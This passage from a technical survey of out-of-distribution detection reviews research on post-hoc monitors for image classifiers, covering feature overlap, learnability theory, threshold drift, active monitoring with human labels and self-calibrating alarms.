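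The loss of information can be worse when all the training images are of one kind, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. The general look of a tissue slide doesn't help to tell one tissue class from another, so training does not favor keeping the features that distinguish a slide from a holiday photograph. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Class Subspace* on eight such datasets with a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate features. In six datasets, the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, was within 15% of the number of classes.

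Even then, the features usually still differed. In 38 of 40 experiments with ordinary training, the part of the features outside the main directions was longer on average for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Yang and colleagues therefore do not rule out a score that could recover the signal. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training on a single domain discards all information about the domain. In its example, a monitor that accepts 95% of familiar inputs misses 53% of handwritten digits. A monitor with no information would miss 95%, so the features still differed in some usable way.

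A second network can supply information that the classifier discarded. Yang and colleagues built a monitor on features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a large and varied image collection. It missed only 1% of the images from other domains, but 81% of those showing new classes from the same domain. An engineer could therefore use DINOv2 to catch images from other domains and the classifier's own features to look for new classes, but would have to run two networks. Yang and colleagues instead retrained the classifiers, using DINOv2 to guide the training. This cut the miss rates of three scores by 11 to 13 percentage points, but the method is no longer post-hoc because it changes the classifier.

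### Differences hidden among irrelevant directions

Even if the features contain the difference, a monitor built from familiar data may not detect it. Suppose the features are independent with a variance of 1, and unfamiliar images differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. The Mahalanobis distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of 97%. Adding 99 features that carry no information lowers it to about 67%, and adding 499 lowers it to about 58%. The shift has not changed, but it adds little to the distance compared with the random variation summed over all the other features.

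Li and colleagues measured this effect on the four ImageNet networks. They computed the principal components (the directions of largest variance) of familiar and unfamiliar features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the linear oracle. The gain is slightly overstated because they used the test images to choose how many components to keep.

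An engineer cannot make this selection without knowing which kind of unfamiliar input to expect. On one transformer, the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection much worse for texture photographs and for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to pick out useful directions from familiar data alone, but on the transformers they brought little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

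*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses Li and colleagues' argument and finds the same gap on other data. In one test, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 received CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier trained on features from both datasets separated them with an AUROC of 95%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 64%. The network had learned features that distinguish the two datasets, but neither score made good use of them. When a CIFAR-10 network received images of house numbers, Mahalanobis distance reached 99.9%, so training on examples from both datasets could hardly have improved detection.

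Balachandran also proves, for a simple case, why familiar data cannot solve this problem. If familiar and unfamiliar features follow Gaussians with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations, but not on its direction. We cannot tell from the familiar data which direction will matter.

### What a linear oracle can establish

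Li and colleagues treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a linear classifier can fail on groups that do not overlap. Suppose two familiar classes lie near −3 and 3 on a single feature, and all unfamiliar images lie near 0. A linear score can only rise or fall with the feature, so it ranks half of the familiar images above the unfamiliar ones and half below, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean separates the same images perfectly.

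The oracle also learns from a limited number of examples, so it may miss the best linear rule. Its error therefore only estimates how poorly a linear rule separates the features, and the lowest error any monitor could reach may be smaller.

The counterexample uses only one feature, and with hundreds of features a linear rule can often separate such groups. *MOOD* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear classifiers as oracles for networks that predict the properties of materials. Over 264 settings, the linear oracles had an average AUROC of 54.3% and the nonlinear ones 54.2%, so allowing curved boundaries did not improve the average. This is only weak evidence about image classifiers, because in most of these settings neither oracle separated the groups much better than chance.

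In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best of six existing scores consistently did worse than the linear oracle, though future monitors might outperform it.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar images

A logit-based score measures uncertainty about the label, not how unfamiliar the image is. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects. For an ordinary ImageNet picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, the classifier may assign a probability of 0.5 to "keyboard" and 0.5 to "mouse". Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images with several valid labels. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

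As with the two similar dog breeds, an OOD monitor should accept the desk picture, but an OMS monitor can reasonably reject it for label uncertainty if only one label counts as correct. If both labels count, the prediction is correct, and rejecting the picture is a false alarm for either monitor.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, report that existing OOD detectors have trouble separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This matters if the two cases lead to different actions, for instance if only unfamiliar images go to a person who collects new classes. A system that only blocks wrong predictions does not need to separate them, because it should reject both.

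A confident mistake on a new class counts as a miss whichever target the monitor is given. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. At 95% acceptance, the highest softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy each missed over 60%. On photographs of striped textures, all four scores did about as well as guessing.

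Their language experiment is harder to interpret. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the four scores missed 95% to 96% of the inputs, as many as random rejection would miss. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the accepted predictions may have been correct, and an OMS monitor should accept correct predictions.

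### Proposed cures

Combining features and logits helps only if the two fail on different images. Whether they do varies with the network and the threat, as the earlier results for ViM and for the sum of Mahalanobis and softmax scores showed. If two images have the same features, adding the logits does not help tell them apart.

Many overlaps are only partial, however. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that unfamiliar images partly activate the features typical of the one class they most resemble. iNaturalist pictures that a transformer labelled "plant pot" activated the typical plant-pot features, but hardly any of those for "rosehip". Denipitiyage and colleagues model an unfamiliar image as matching features specific to one class but lacking those that related classes share. A real truck might also get fairly high logits for "car" and "bus", while a dog misclassified as a truck might not.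 A monitor that uses all the logits could then detect the dog even if its top logit looks normal.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give a uniform softmax output on a set of example outliers. This changes the classifier's weights, so it is not post-hoc. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 other ImageNet classes. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed also fell by more than 10% across the test sets.

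Benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit of outlier exposure when a test set closely resembles the outliers used. On CIFAR-100, *GEODE* (2026) found that such a resemblance in one of the two near-OOD test sets inflated the average near-OOD result by about 11 AUROC points.

**Ensembles and Bayesian methods** look for disagreement between several plausible models. They split the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

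$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the second is their disagreement. If two models give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total entropy is 0.69, of which 0.37 is disagreement. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.69 but the disagreement is zero. An ambiguous but familiar image should produce the second pattern, so disagreement looks like a better sign of unfamiliarity than total entropy.

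Li and colleagues object that disagreement between plausible models vanishes as familiar training data are added, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the plausible weights became more alike, and detection worsened toward the level of a single model.

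This is good evidence about Bayesian final layers, but the argument is weaker for ensembles of separately trained networks, which the experiment did not test. Deep networks with different weights can agree on all familiar images and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, and training on more familiar images may not remove that disagreement.

An extra "unknown" class works only for inputs that resemble the examples used to train it, as the keyboard and porcupine experiment showed. Density models don't use the classifier's features, but a low density doesn't necessarily mean that an input is likely to be unfamiliar.

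Larger models and more data help, but slowly. Even for the largest of twelve networks, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%, and the existing scores did worse.

Li and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of the softmax score against accuracy for 54 networks. AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so those networks had already been trained on classes that the test treats as new. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks trained in different ways, using 21 post-hoc scores, and found that higher accuracy does not generally mean better detection.

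More recent networks still have this problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 mislabelled pictures from the ImageNet validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc scores. The best combination, a DINOv3 network with 7 billion parameters and the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance, missed 64.4% of the pictures at 95% acceptance. With 655 pictures, the margin of error is about 4 points. Image-text models still missed at least 51%, even when given lists of possible unfamiliar classes.

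This test is deliberately hard, because human checkers had once accepted each picture as an example of the wrong class. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, which would have taught the classifiers to treat some of these objects as familiar. A system should miss far fewer unfamiliar objects if most of those it receives are unrelated to its classes.

### When detection is learnable

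These experiments cover particular networks and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm that sees only familiar training data can be sure to succeed. A situation $D$ in their theory consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the share $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs. The risk $R_D(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss, counting both wrong labels and failures to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if some algorithm $A$, given $n$ familiar training examples $S$, satisfies

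$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ in the set,}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains the classifiers the algorithm may choose from and $\epsilon(n)$ falls to zero as $n$ grows. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for every situation in the set.

If the set includes all situations, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial $\mathcal{H}$, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. An input of 0.7 should be accepted if $\alpha$, the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, is below half, and rejected if it is above half. More training data would not help, because they contain no information about $\alpha$ or the unfamiliar distribution. The theorem for this case requires that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$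 makes no errors on familiar inputs and that some classifier, possibly a different one, makes none on unfamiliar inputs. In this example, a classifier that accepts everything meets the first condition and one that rejects everything meets the second.

Removing the overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping situations if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ rejects it;
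- $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept.

Fixed-size neural networks normally meet these conditions if the number of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks and for softmax and energy scores built on them, a large enough network makes detection learnable over these situations if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this doesn't help in practice, because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and no training set covers a noticeable part of them.

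The positive results hold for narrower sets of situations. When there are finitely many familiar distributions and inputs are bounded, there is an exact condition for detection to be learnable. It is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. If a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as in far OOD, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds given enough data, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. In near OOD, familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable.

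Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty remains even with a metric that does not depend on the unknown share $\alpha$.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting the required number of examples vary from case to case. They confirm that even then, detection is not always learnable when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates the two distributions, or if they do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors work because real data often have such properties.

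These properties have to hold in the signal that a post-hoc monitor reads. Cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but their features in the three-class network largely overlap. The guarantee for nearest neighbours would then apply to a monitor that reads the images but not to one that reads the features.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An engineer with examples of an unfamiliar class can check whether a monitor is weak because of overlap or because of irrelevant directions in the features. They can train a small classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using those features, then compare its AUROC on held-out images with the monitor's. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers are worth trying.

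| Classifier trained on both groups | Monitor | Likely cause | Worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | The features overlap | An earlier layer, the image itself or a second network |
| High AUROC | Low AUROC | The difference lies in few directions | Selecting directions or training a monitor with examples of this threat |

It is reasonable to look at earlier layers because the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap more with depth. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found more overlap at the last layer of a DINOv3 network than earlier in the network, using CIFAR-10 images as the familiar data.

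A mistake in the test can also produce a high AUROC for the classifier and a low one for the monitor. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a monitor that was supposed to flag office memos as unfamiliar documents. The network had been trained on memos, and the monitor's reference data still included them, so the monitor correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the monitor's AUROC rose to 91.1%.

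Removing a class only from the monitor's reference data is quicker, but it overstates how well the monitor detects unseen classes, because the network has still learned to separate the removed class from the others. Training does not teach a network to do this for a class it has never seen. In Balachandran's tests on CIFAR images, this method gave an AUROC between 81% and 100%.

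## Fixed boundaries after deployment

Engineers set a monitor's boundary with the data they have before deployment. The classifier, the set of known classes and the inputs can all change afterwards, and a boundary that stays put has several limits:

- **It gives no sense of distance.** A basic box monitor rejects slight and extreme deviations alike.
- **It doesn't learn from repetition.** The hundredth picture of a new traffic sign sets off the same alarm as the first, even if a person has identified all the earlier ones.
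- **It doesn't follow a retrained classifier.** Retraining can change what a neuron responds to, so a range recorded from the old network may mean nothing for the new one.
- **It doesn't adjust to a new mix of inputs.** In the earlier example of a common and a rare traffic sign, the false-alarm rates were 3% and 23%, or 5% overall. If the car moves to a region where both signs are equally common, the overall rate rises to 13%.

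A graded score solves only the problem of distance.

### How drift raises the false-alarm rate

Suppose the suspicion scores of good inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of them. If summer light then brightens the images and raises every score by the same amount, the same threshold accepts fewer than 95% of good inputs.

| Amount added to every score | False-alarm rate |
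|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |

If the system makes 10,000 good predictions a day, a drift of one standard deviation raises false alarms from 500 to 2,600 a day.

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the OOD monitor has fixed limits on brightness and three other image properties. It rejected 19% of the network's correct outputs on unaltered images and 80% after mild brightening. The box monitor, which uses the network's own outputs, rejected 8% of correct outputs before the brightening and only 12% after. But its low sensitivity also let errors through. Under the strongest brightening, the network was wrong on 60% of the images, and the box monitor accepted two thirds of those errors.

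*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured the effect more broadly, across 96 combinations of data and network. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19.4% on new in-distribution data when they were set on training data, and 10.0% when they were set on held-out data. The gap therefore comes from differences between training and test data, and any drift after deployment would add to it.

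### A graded distance from the box

Lukina and colleagues replaced the yes/no check of the box monitor with a distance. For a cluster with centre $c$, and a box around it with half-width $r_i$ in dimension $i$, the distance of a new activation $p$ is

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

If the predicted class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. In the earlier two-neuron example, box A has its centre at (1.2, 2.3) and half-widths of 0.2 and 0.3. The point (1.42, 2.3), just outside the box, has a distance of 0.22/0.2 = 1.1. The point (2.0, 1.5), in the gap between the clusters, has a distance of 4.

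A threshold of 1 reproduces the box only when the cluster centre is the midpoint of the box, as it is here. In a lopsided cluster, the centre and midpoint differ. For example, training values of 0, 0 and 3 have a mean of 1 and a box half-width of 1.5, so a threshold of 1 accepts values from −0.5 to 2.5 and rejects the training value 3.

### Asking a person for labels

Lukina and colleagues use this distance in a procedure they call active monitoring. It works on a copy of the network, so the deployed classifier stays as it is:

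1. The copy classifies an input, and the monitor compares the distance with a threshold for the predicted class. Every threshold starts at 1.
2. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor asks a person for the correct label and reports the distance as a measure of how unusual the input is.
3. If the prediction was right, the alarm was false. Once the share of justified alarms falls below 90%, the monitor updates its cluster centres and raises the threshold of the class concerned.
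4. If the prediction was wrong, the labelled image joins the training data. When enough images of a new class have arrived, or the copy's accuracy has fallen too far, the copy gets a new output layer and further training. The monitor then adds clusters for the new class.

The new threshold for class $y$ is

$$d_y^* + \big(d(p) - d_y^*\big)\cdot\frac{s^*}{s},$$

where $s$ is the number of images of that class collected so far and $s^*$ is the number required to learn a class. With $s^* = 300$ and $s = 600$, a false alarm at a distance of 1.5 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.25. The fraction keeps a single odd image from moving the boundary far once the class has many images. Because only false alarms trigger the rule, it can raise a threshold but never lower one.

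Lukina and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, clothing and German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST (letters and digits). They first trained each network on about half of the classes. They compared the graded monitor with a box monitor, a softmax monitor that rejected predictions below 0.9, and random rejection. All four used the same rules for retraining the network and the same limit on questions (5% of the training images, or 10% for EMNIST). The table gives the precision of the alarms, averaged over five runs, with the highest number of classes learned in brackets.

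| Dataset (classes at start / in total) | Questions allowed | Graded distance | Box | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (5 / 10) | 3,000 | 81% (10) | 60% (10) | 71% (10) | 48% (6) |
| Clothing (5 / 10) | 3,000 | 74% (9) | 54% (9) | 70% (10) | 50% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 (5 / 10) | 2,500 | 75% (10) | 61% (10) | 53% (10) | 41% (10) |
| Traffic signs (22 / 43) | 1,960 | 67% (37) | 70% (38) | 75% (34) | 29% (25) |
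| EMNIST (24 / 47) | 11,280 | 81% (42) | 71% (47) | 69% (47) | 39% (47) |

The graded monitor had the highest precision on four of the five datasets, but it never learned more classes than the box monitor. On EMNIST it learned five fewer classes than random rejection, which suggests that it missed some novelties. On every dataset except the traffic signs, it also made the fewest queries, and its query rate fell over time. The softmax monitor's query rate tended to rise during the run, probably because the network's confidence was lower on newly learned classes.

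On traffic signs, the adapted copy reached 87% accuracy, close to the 88% of a network trained on all classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 54%, compared with 79%. Lukina and colleagues therefore describe the copy as an assistant to the monitor, not a replacement for the original network.

### What active monitoring assumes

The experiments assume a person who answers immediately and is always right. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that in some fields, such as medical imaging, nobody may be able to give the correct label. If the person confirms a wrong prediction, the monitor may raise its threshold and accept similar errors later.

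The monitor also needed about 300 labelled images of a new digit, or 5% of the usual number per class, before it started to learn that digit. For CIFAR-10 it needed 1%, or 50 images. A household robot that meets a new object once a day would need ten months to collect 300 images, even if the monitor caught every one.

The old boundary remains in use until retraining finishes. In the 2023 extended version of their paper, Lukina and colleagues report that rebuilding the monitor on a laptop processor took about a minute for digits and 41 minutes for CIFAR-10. They suggest delaying such updates in time-critical systems.

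Novelties were also unusually common in these tests, making up about half of the inputs at the start. A monitor with 81% precision on that mix would have only 4% precision if one input in a hundred were novel, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate. Its threshold would then keep rising.

The most serious weakness is that the monitor's evaluation uses only the inputs it rejected. If 90 of 100 alarms are justified, its precision is 90% whether it missed ten bad inputs or a thousand. The estimate of the copy's accuracy has the same bias because it also uses images from the rejected inputs.

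### Alarm rates and random audits

An operator can log the alarm rate without any labels. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, and separate rates for each predicted class help, since a rise in one class can hide a fall in another. But a steady rate is weak evidence that all is well. The figures of Dario and colleagues for their box monitor show why:

| Noise added to the runway images | Alarm rate | Network wrong | Errors among accepted outputs |
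|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| Light | 15% | 32% | 33% |
| Medium | 18% | 60% | 69% |
| Heavy | 13% | 82% | 89% |

Under heavy noise, the alarm rate was nearly back to normal, even though the network got four out of five images wrong. An operator who checked 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs would have found about 89 errors instead of the usual 18.

When errors are rare, an audit has to be larger. If 1% of accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 100 contains no errors 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor has to check about 300 predictions and find no errors.

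Repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms about the monitor itself. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) finds that common drift detectors do not control this risk over continuous monitoring, and proposes a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

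### Using audits to move the boundary

Audits can also set the threshold. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), a person labels every rejected input and a random share $p$ of the accepted ones. Each unfamiliar input found among the accepted ones counts $1/p$ times. Suppose the monitor rejects 100 unfamiliar inputs, and an audit of 20% of the accepted ones finds 10 more. The estimated number of misses is 10/0.2 = 50, so the estimated miss rate is 50/(100 + 50) = 33%.

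Their system starts by sending every input to a person. It relaxes the threshold only when an upper confidence limit on the miss rate is below a target such as 5%. Even for a single threshold chosen in advance, meeting a 5% target with 95% confidence requires 59 unfamiliar inputs without a miss. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a person has to label about 59,000 inputs first.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. It trains a small network on the classifier's penultimate features to separate familiar images from the unfamiliar ones that people have found. In the main tests, which used CIFAR-10, 20% of the inputs were unfamiliar and the audit covered 20% of accepted inputs. ASAT and a method that adapted only the threshold both kept the miss rate below 5% as long as the kind of unfamiliar input stayed the same. Starting from the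 energy score, ASAT eventually accepted over 40% more familiar images than the threshold-only method.

Yamada and colleagues changed the unfamiliar data after 50,000 inputs. When the new images were harder to detect, the miss rate temporarily rose above 5%. In one such test it rose further for ASAT than for the threshold-only method, because ASAT had specialised in the old images. Using only recent data sped up the recovery but reduced the share of familiar images accepted. The method's formal guarantee holds only if the data do not change, and it applies to a more cautious variant than the one used in the experiments.

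ASAT also requires a lot of labelling. If it accepted 80% of familiar images and 5% of unfamiliar ones under this mix, a person would still have to label 48% of all inputs. A small fixed audit that only warns the operator needs fewer labels than one that has to support every change of the threshold.

### Recalibrating without labels

Some monitors adjust their threshold using only the alarm rate. With a target rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\eta$, each alarm raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, and each accepted input lowers it by $\eta\alpha$. With a 10% target, the increases and decreases cancel out when one input in ten causes an alarm, so the long-run rate returns to 10% after a lasting change of any size.

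In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how faults affect the alarm rate when the threshold adjusts itself. If a fault suddenly raises every score by $\delta$ and persists, it causes about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total, and then the alarm rate returns to normal. With $\eta = 0.05$, a jump of two standard deviations causes about 40 extra alarms. If a fault instead raises the scores by a small amount $c$ at every step, the alarm rate increases by $c/\eta$, however large the fault becomes. In a simulation, a slow fault reached eight standard deviations while the alarm rate, measured over a moving window, never exceeded 14%, because the threshold rose with the scores. Logging the threshold would reveal that rise, but not whether a fault or harmless drift caused it.

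No decision rule can fully solve this problem. A monitor may have to tolerate harmless drifts of up to $v$ per step in either direction. If the light lowers the scores by $v$ per step while a fault raises them by $2v$, the scores rise by $v$, which harmless drift alone could also cause. Atarmla proves this limit for every rule that maintains its false-alarm rate across all the tolerated drifts.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives a similar limit for unfamiliar images. Suppose 5% of the inputs are unfamiliar and look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the familiar ones. Together these groups make up 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could also consist only of familiar inputs after a drift, so a monitor with a 10% false-alarm limit may reject at most 10% of it and catches at most 10/14.5 = 69% of the unfamiliar inputs. The paper's label-free method for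 setting the threshold averaged 4.2% false alarms, below the 10% target, and achieved about two thirds of the recall of an ideally set threshold.

Adding unlabelled inputs to a monitor's reference data is riskier. The same paper tested detectors that store suspicious inputs as examples of unfamiliar data. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, over 90% of the stored examples were familiar, and the AUROC fell by 16 points on average. Comparing inputs with a frozen set of familiar data before storing them prevented this drop, but detection was no better than without adaptation. Correct labels do not guarantee a gain either. In tests on time series, *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) updated detectors only with samples labelled as normal, and detection sometimes improved, sometimes hardly changed and sometimes got worse.

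### Learning from outcomes

Each attempt a robot makes at a task ends in success or failure, so it can often get labels without extra work. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) used these outcomes to update monitors for models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Each monitor is a small network that predicts failure from the model's internal activations, much like a monitor for a classifier, although these models are not classifiers. After each attempt, the method refits only the monitor's last layer and keeps it close to the original weights while there are few outcomes.

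They replayed 434 recorded runs of four such models, in which the task and the model's weights changed without warning. After the change, the frozen monitor had an AUROC of 53.6%, close to guessing. Moving its threshold could not have helped, because that does not affect how the monitor ranks the runs. The updated monitor reached 65.6%, and a monitor rebuilt at the moment of the change reached 61.3%. The updated monitor was no better than the frozen one in the first ten runs after a change, but in runs 21 to 30 it reached 71%, compared with 51% for the frozen one.

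On the original task, where nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse than the frozen one, averaging 56% against 62%. In simulation, the updated monitor beat the frozen one on four of five test suites, but by only 2 to 5 points. None of the tests ran the monitor live on a robot.

Jadhav and colleagues move the threshold only after successful attempts, since only those can produce a false alarm. In one simulated test, this kept the false-alarm rate at 8% and caught 94% of failures by the end of the attempt. When the threshold was updated after every attempt, failures raised it, and the monitor caught only 29% of them. Updating only after successes still allowed the false-alarm rate to rise to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

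### After a rejection

Lukina and colleagues do not specify what the system does while it waits for a label. In the medical example of Vishwakarma and colleagues, a specialist diagnoses the rejected brain scan, and that diagnosis also serves as the label. A moving car can't wait for a reviewer, so it needs an automatic fallback. If that fallback uses the same camera as the classifier, a change in lighting may make both fail at once.

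Human review also has limited capacity. In the brightness example, a team that can check 1,000 images a day could handle the original 500 false alarms but not 2,600. The operator has to decide in advance what happens to the rest, because accepting them when the queue is full would mean ignoring the monitor's alarms just when conditions have changed.

If alarms stay frequent after recalibration, the classifier itself may need replacing. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) treat adaptation as temporary and pair it with a statistical test that warns when a model must go offline for retraining.

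Acting on an alarm can also make it impossible to check whether the alarm was right. If a robot stops halfway through a task, nobody learns whether it would have failed, though a person can still label a rejected photograph. Engineers can avoid this problem during a supervised trial by recording the alarms without acting on them.
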